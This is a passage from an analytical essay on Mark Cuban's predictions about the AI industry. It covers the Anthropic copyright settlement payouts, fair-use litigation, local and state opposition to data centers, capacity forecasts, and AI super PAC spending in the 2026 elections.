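| The same, with an agent entitled to 15% of the author's half | 42.5% | $1,329 |
| A textbook with a 10% royalty, if the publisher wins the share it claims | 10% | $313 |
| The book is not on the settlement's list | None | $0 |

The Authors Guild assumes that most agents won't ask for a commission. The textbook figure is also uncertain because authors can dispute the publisher's claim before a court-appointed official.

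Authors will get the money in installments. The first is $2,203.56 per book, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), or about $1,100 for an author who splits it with a publisher. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November. The rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund, due in September 2027.

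The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. Its authors will together receive roughly the same amount, in thousands of small payments. Some authors were furious that publishers would get half, though the authors' half is much larger than their usual share of sales. Others get nothing because their publishers never registered the copyright. Their anger at publishers supports Cuban's advice, because Anthropic is paying close to the "billions" he had in mind for the whole industry, and arguments over the split have undone much of the goodwill the money might have earned, though a payment that follows a lawsuit would probably not have earned much anyway.

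A voluntary license can pay authors more. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* describes a deal between HarperCollins and a technology company, widely believed to be Microsoft, worth $5,000 per book. An even split with the publisher would give the author $2,500.

According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. The settlement is not a license, and authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce or anything the company does later. The lawsuit alleged that Anthropic had copied as many as seven million titles, but the settlement covers only 482,460. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits.

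### The case for training without permission

AI companies argue that they don't need artists' permission to train on their work. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) explains their main defense, fair use, a legal principle that allows some unauthorized uses of copyrighted work. The companies say a model studies existing works to create new content. A novelist also learns from other people's books and owes their authors only the price of a copy.

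They can also argue that the public benefits from models trained on as much human knowledge as possible. ROSS Intelligence, a startup that trained a legal search tool on summaries from its rival Westlaw, told an appeals court that its use of the summaries had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Some authors are sympathetic. One commenter on Writer Beware's article wrote that a relative with several books in the settlement was happy for the books to help answer people's questions, and happy to be paid.

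Licensing everything could also leave AI to the richest companies. At HarperCollins's price, seven million books would cost $35 billion, far more than a university or startup could pay. The argument is less convincing from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, whose combined spending plans for 2026 were more than 18 times that amount. Lawmakers could exempt small developers or set a low standard fee.

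American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in the Anthropic case that it was, but he treated the company's use of pirated copies to acquire books as a separate issue, as Silicon Canals explains, so Anthropic ended up paying for piracy and not for training. Another California judge ruled for Meta the same month, but said that such copying will often be illegal.

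ROSS lost its appeal on 29 September 2026, The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The court held that ROSS's use of Westlaw's summaries was not fair use, but distinguished its search tool from generative AI. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had noted before the appeal was argued that ROSS competed more directly with the owner of its training material than most AI companies do. A chatbot that writes novels might compete with novelists, but it is harder to show that it reduces a particular book's sales. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

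If AI companies win those cases, artists will have no legal claim to payment for training, and Cuban's argument about goodwill will be one of the few reasons left to pay them. If the companies lose, they will need licenses, but often from studios, labels and publishers rather than artists. SAG-AFTRA has said it could return to the subject if courts find that training requires consent. Its members would then have to bargain with the studios for a share of the license fees. The 2026 contract lets them discuss a share but does not guarantee one.

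## Whether opposition has slowed construction, and whether political money can stop it

Cuban predicted that AI companies would fall far short of the capacity they need unless they won over working people, and that spending on politicians would not save them. By early December 2026, the second prediction had held up better. Opponents had delayed many data centers and stopped some, but builders had already started on most of the capacity due in 2027. Any large shortfall would come in 2028, and Texas would probably account for much of it.

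### How a project stops

A local board can stop a data center by refusing to rezone the land, though the developer may sue, as in Saline Township. Opponents can also sue, for instance by arguing that officials gave too little notice of a hearing, and the developer may give up before the case ends even if it would have won. In July 2026, Quality Technology Services abandoned its plan for a 2,100-acre data center near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after local protests and legal challenges, S&P Global reports.

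A moratorium stops officials from approving anything for a set period, so it hurts only projects that need an approval during that time. A developer that already has its permits can keep building. A halt to grid connections works similarly, except that a developer may have nearly finished a building before learning that it can't get power.

Losing a tax break makes a project less profitable, but it doesn't stop anyone from building. If a $9 billion campus contains $6 billion of computers and related equipment, a 6% sales tax on that equipment costs the owner $360 million. By late August 2026, eight states had cut data center tax subsidies that year and 17 more were considering it, according to *Greg Abbott turned from data center ‘epicenter’ booster to skeptic* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

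### What the counts of blocked projects measure

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* found that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The blocked projects made up little more than a quarter of the total.

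The numbers then grew quickly. The firm counted $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $156 billion for the full year, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period, Fortune (2026) reports. In October, the National Security Institute valued stalled or blocked projects at more than $100 billion, which seems low because Data Center Watch had counted more in a single quarter.

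These totals include the full value of delayed projects, so a $10 billion campus delayed by three months counts as much as one its developer abandons. Adding the quarterly totals together could count a project more than once, because the same project may run into trouble in several quarters. A few very large projects can also make up much of a total. The 75 projects in early 2026 averaged about $1.7 billion each, but the $43 billion data center in Saline Township would be a third of the quarter's total on its own.

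Dollars are also a poor guide to how much computing power the companies lost, because a total may mix prices that include the computers with prices that don't. Meta's planned data center in Piqua, Ohio, would cost $1 billion and draw up to 1.4 gigawatts (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). That price can hardly include the computers, which make up about two thirds of the cost of a large AI campus.

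The totals also don't separate canceled projects from relocated ones. If a county refuses a $2 billion data center and the developer builds it 40 miles away, the total rises by $2 billion even though the developer loses only some time. The totals may also include projects that were failing anyway because they had no customer. But they leave out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check how much each problem affects the totals.

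A different tracker, from the research firm Sightline, listed far fewer outright cancellations. It had only nine in February 2026, and most other troubled projects were only delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

### The capacity at risk, in gigawatts

*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis and published two days before the November midterms, forecast 33.8 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 in the 20 states with the most. Builders had already started on roughly 25 gigawatts of that, about three quarters, so the election could do little to stop those projects. The forecast for 2028 was 62.2 gigawatts nationwide, and construction had not begun on most of it.

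SemiAnalysis had also estimated in September that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity were in places with local moratoriums or other restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced a delay. Most of the rest either had legal protection or didn't need the relevant approval until after the pause was due to expire. The delayed capacity equals about 2% of the 2028 forecast, which doesn't look like the start of a severe shortfall.

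But the September estimate was mainly about towns and counties. Since then, state governments have become a much bigger obstacle.

### What the states did in 2026

State legislators proposed many data center bills early in the year but passed few of them. Data Center Watch reports that they filed more than 300 in the first six weeks, and that one bill fell a single House vote short of making Maine the first state to ban data centers. By July, lawmakers in 14 states other than New York had considered bills to ban or delay construction. Six of those bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed another.

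On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, halted construction of large data centers for up to a year. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared this would embolden other Democrats. Less than three weeks later, a Republican governor did more damage to the industry's plans.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had courted data centers for years. But in June he told regulators to make them pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need and called for phasing out their tax incentives, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott*. On 3 August he stopped new grid approvals until the state had audited the projects waiting to connect. The Texas Tribune reports that the audit covers each project's ownership, expected power and water use, cooling method, tax breaks and efforts to limit harm to its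 neighbors. Abbott wanted the state to refuse a connection to any project that failed.

About 1,800 projects stalled, which together had requested around 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, so most of them could never have opened. Lichtenberg notes that a measure that tries to count only projects further along in planning gives about 100 gigawatts for Texas. Barkin and colleagues expect the state to add close to 30% of the national total in 2028, or about 18 gigawatts. Treating the 474 gigawatts as lost capacity would greatly exaggerate the effect of the pause.

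Later in August, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered that data centers get local community approval before they receive building permits. His Republican opponent had accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. The order is closer to Cuban's advice than New York's pause is, because a developer can still build if it persuades the community.

Texas tightened its restrictions on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers. Some developers had planned to avoid the grid by generating their own electricity, usually with gas turbines. Turbines need an air permit, so the new order blocked the main way around the first one. On 9 October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

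CoreWeave and two other companies had already agreed to meet the Texas standards, while at least one developer dropped its project instead. In *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers*, Martin (2026) reports that the pushback has forced developers to seek permission from communities, which they had rarely needed before.

### What a long freeze in Texas could cost

Despite his reversal, Abbott lost on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she also wants data center companies to hire skilled union labor and stop using nondisclosure agreements. She backed tax breaks for data centers in 2023, so she may be open to a deal.

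The Texas legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027. If permits stay frozen until its new laws take effect in late summer, the freeze will have lasted close to a year. Barkin and colleagues estimate that waiting for the legislature would cost developers five to nine months more than restarting in December, which had been the likeliest outcome under Abbott. A rough upper limit on the loss in 2028 is

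*capacity due in a year × months lost ÷ 12.*

With 18 gigawatts due in Texas, a delay of five to nine months would push 7.5 to 13.5 gigawatts into 2029, or 12% to 22% of the national forecast. This assumes that capacity would have opened evenly through the year and that every project is delayed. Many won't be, because they already have their permits. If only 7.5% of the Texas capacity were delayed, the share SemiAnalysis found in places with local restrictions, about 1.4 gigawatts would slip. The actual amount is probably between these estimates, because a statewide freeze is harder to avoid than a county moratorium.

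SemiAnalysis also found 5.7 gigawatts of 2028 capacity in states, mainly Ohio and Oregon, where a pause was likely whoever won. Adding Texas brings the exposed capacity to about 24 gigawatts, nearly two fifths of the forecast. In a broader estimate after the election, Goldman Sachs concluded that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of planned capacity.

The new governor can't decide alone whether a project goes ahead, because no single Texas office has that power, and local officials may resist sweeping state limits, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Ellis County, which leads the state in permit requests, voted for Abbott. Banks had already become choosier about which projects to finance, and a developer that can't tell its lender when permits will resume may lose its loan before any vote goes against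 the project.

### Limits that have nothing to do with the public

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, described other obstacles in November 2026: delays in connecting data centers to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Chip packaging joins processors and memory into a single working part. Power equipment includes transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that a building can use it. These limits would slow construction even without local opposition.

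In a given year,

*new capacity = the least that permits, power or chips will allow.*

Suppose developers have permits for 60 gigawatts of data centers, electricity for 50 and chips for 45, so they can open 45. If towns refused sites for 15 of the permitted 60 gigawatts, developers could still open 45, provided the remaining sites had enough power. If towns refused 25, developers would have permits for only 35 and would open 10 fewer. Real sites are less interchangeable, and a county may well refuse the only site with a spare power line.

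Construction was already running late before any state stopped it. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were behind schedule. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) reports that, according to Sightline, companies had announced up to 12 gigawatts for completion in 2026 but by April had broken ground on only about a third of the projects. Analysts expected roughly half to miss their dates. Half of the 12 gigawatts would be 6, four times the capacity that SemiAnalysis thought local restrictions were delaying in September. The two firms count different projects, so the comparison is rough.

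Companies are also already short of capacity, as Cuban warned they would be. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* gives the real estate firm CBRE's figures for North America's main data center markets in the first half of 2026. Supply had grown by a third in a year, to 10.9 gigawatts, and a record 7.5 gigawatts was under construction. Yet only 1.4% of the space was vacant, and customers had already leased 80% of what was under construction.

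That shortage is weak evidence for Cuban's warning, though. Vacancy had been almost as low a year earlier, at 1.6%, before the backlash reached its height. Demand for computing was growing faster than anyone could build capacity. Opposition makes such a shortage worse if permits are the scarcest input, but they probably weren't in most of the country in 2026.

But public opposition can worsen the other shortages. A new data center may need a transmission line through several counties, and residents can fight the line as well as the building. Texas's permit freeze also blocked onsite generation, which developers were using partly because grid connections were slow. This would make it hard to tell whether a late project was waiting for power or for public consent.

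### The industry's super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The AI industry has two rival networks of them. One, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

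The rival network, Public First (not the polling firm of the same name), wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money goes toward elections.

Both networks are mainly concerned with how government regulates AI, which is separate from local decisions about construction in places like Piqua. A congressman elected with Leading the Future's help can't rezone land in Ohio. He could vote for a law like the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up construction of projects such as data centers, but it had not passed the Senate by late August. The 2026 elections therefore tested whether the industry's money could win political support in Washington more than whether it could secure permission to build.

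### The primaries

Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York City who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Stan gives slightly higher figures for his race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in his favor.

Bores lost, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted while spending about half as much as its rival. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other politicians might still have learned to fear the network, but the race is weak evidence about the effect of AI money in general, because industry donors backed both sides.

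*Data Centers Were the Biggest Losers of the Week* (Gil, 2026) reports that AI-friendly candidates also lost primaries in Utah the week of Cuban's post.

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

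### Why a high success rate can mean very little

A super PAC that backs candidates who are going to win anyway can report an impressive record. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it should expect about 44 winners out of 50, a success rate of 88%. If it then lost all ten close races, its rate would still be about 78%. The useful measure is

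*wins with the money − wins expected without it.*

The cryptocurrency industry has also backed many candidates who were already likely to win. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that of the 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the company Coinbase, 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning. Backing such candidates doesn't show that the industry can win over voters, though it may still be worthwhile, since a legislator may be more willing to take a donor's call.

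### The midterms of 3 November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, according to White's tracker. Among competitive general elections, they spent the most in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The table shows the AI money, some of it spent on primaries, in each competitive race that had a result by the morning after the election and for which White reports a figure.

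| Race | AI group and sum | Side it took | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million | For Darline Graham, Republican | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers, Republican | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 | For Rhett Marques, Republican | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins, Republican | No |
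| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans, Republican | Yes |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout, Republican | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 | For Pete Ricketts, Republican | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson, Republican | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall, Republican | No |

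Only two of the nine candidates the AI groups backed won, but this may just reflect a bad year for Republicans. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and gained more than 260 state legislative seats. Eight of the nine candidates were Republicans, and seven of those lost. The AI money might have made no difference in those races, or it might have helped slightly but not enough to win.

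On the other side of the North Carolina race, Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against Buckhout.

Ohio's Senate race is a better test of data centers as a campaign issue. The Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". In August, according to *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026), the Republicans' Senate campaign committee described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and warned that politicians elsewhere would avoid the next data center if he lost. Husted lost even though the cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $64 million to help him, which also supports Cuban's wider point that money can't always rescue an unpopular cause. But Brown was a well-known former senator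 running in a good year for Democrats, and nobody can say how he would have done without the data center ads.

An NBC News exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It doesn't show how many changed their vote because of them. In several races both candidates attacked data centers, so voters who opposed them had little reason to prefer either candidate on that issue. Michigan's Mike Rogers, for example, had endorsed a one-year moratorium.

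Abbott is probably the clearest evidence for Cuban's warning. The Texas Tribune reports that Hinojosa said Abbott had taken millions from data center executives. If so, the money bought the industry a friendly governor for several years but didn't keep his support when the industry most needed it. He stopped its projects three months before the election and lost anyway. The donations may have delayed his reversal, and the years of easy permits may well have been worth what the executives paid.

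Local officials ran an even greater risk. In Piqua, residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's data center. By the end of August, officials in more than a dozen cities and towns faced recall elections for supporting data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026). A commissioner in a city of 20,000 people may earn little from the job and often meets constituents in person, so angry neighbors probably matter more to that commissioner than a super PAC in Washington does.

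### What the ballot measures bind

CNBC counted 41 local data center ballot measures in 10 states on the same day, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to add a review of certain industrial projects, including data centers. The table sorts the measures using the descriptions in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

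| What voters did | Measures | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data centers entirely | 5 | Binding |
| Banned large data centers, or nearly all of them | 12 | Binding |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Binding until they expire |
| Set up zoning where there was none | 2 | Binding, but allows data centers on suitably zoned land |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Binding, but voters may still say yes |
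| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Binding |
| Refused rezonings or other steps toward particular projects | 6 | Binding for those sites or plans |
| Opposed data centers in advisory votes | 9 | None |
| Rejected an extra review of industrial projects | 1 | Leaves the existing rules in place |

Of the 40 results against data centers, 31 have legal force, and 17 of those are bans of some kind. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its cities, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That limit would still allow data centers that serve a hospital or a bank, but not one that trains a leading AI model.

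The result is more lopsided than public opinion. About two thirds of Americans oppose a local data center, and if most towns are close to that average, nearly all will vote against one. The towns that voted also weren't a random sample. Many held a vote because a developer wanted to build there or opponents had organized a petition, and towns where residents are content with their data centers have no reason to hold one.

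A town's ban also applies only within the town, though a developer that moves may need new studies and perhaps a new power line. A ban may not stop a project that already has its permits. Voters or officials can often undo an ordinary local law, though Edgewater, Florida, made this harder by writing its ban into the city charter.

Piqua also voted for a ban, and the data center planned there could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. If the ban stops it, residents of one small city will have blocked nearly as much capacity as SemiAnalysis thought all local restrictions were delaying in September.

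Voters had favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in 2026. Three more measures were scheduled for December in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota.

### The figures that would settle it by 2028

A reasonable threshold for Cuban's "far far short" would be a quarter less capacity than the companies planned, with public opposition causing most of the gap. Under SemiAnalysis's forecast for the United States, that means fewer than about 47 gigawatts of new capacity in 2028, with at least 8 of the missing gigawatts due to refused or frozen permits. In the worst case above, a long freeze in Texas would remove 13.5 gigawatts, slightly less than a quarter of the forecast, so losses in other states or a shortage of equipment would have to make up the rest.

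The price and use of equipment would help to show what is delaying construction. If companies have large stocks of chips and nowhere to install them, permission is the scarce input and Cuban is right. He is wrong if approved sites sit empty while their owners wait for transformers or memory, even if many towns have voted no. A tracker could publish which approval or delivery each late project was waiting for, and whether the customers of refused projects found space elsewhere.

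Capacity abroad should count too, because Cuban wrote about the computing power the companies need, and a model can often run in another country. If the companies miss their American targets by 15 gigawatts but open 15 gigawatts more than planned in Canada and the Gulf, his prediction will have failed, even though the backlash was very effective in the United States.

Cuban also thought the companies could avoid the predicted shortfall by doing what people asked. If Texas reopens in 2027 because developers agree to hire union labor, pay for their power and reveal their plans, and construction then recovers, he could fairly claim that they took some of his advice. Barkin and colleagues think the industry can accept most such conditions, and Amazon and Google have started to give up nondisclosure agreements. To test whether consent made the difference, someone would have to compare the share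 of their capacity that developers had running by the end of 2028, between those that negotiated with a community before applying and similar ones that didn't.

The 2028 election is the next test of whether political money can stop the opposition. To show that it can, the super PACs' candidates would have to win more close races than forecasters expected before the spending began, and the winners would have to pass a law that makes it easier to build. If the companies spend another $79 million and towns can still refuse them as easily as before, Cuban will have been right about political money too.
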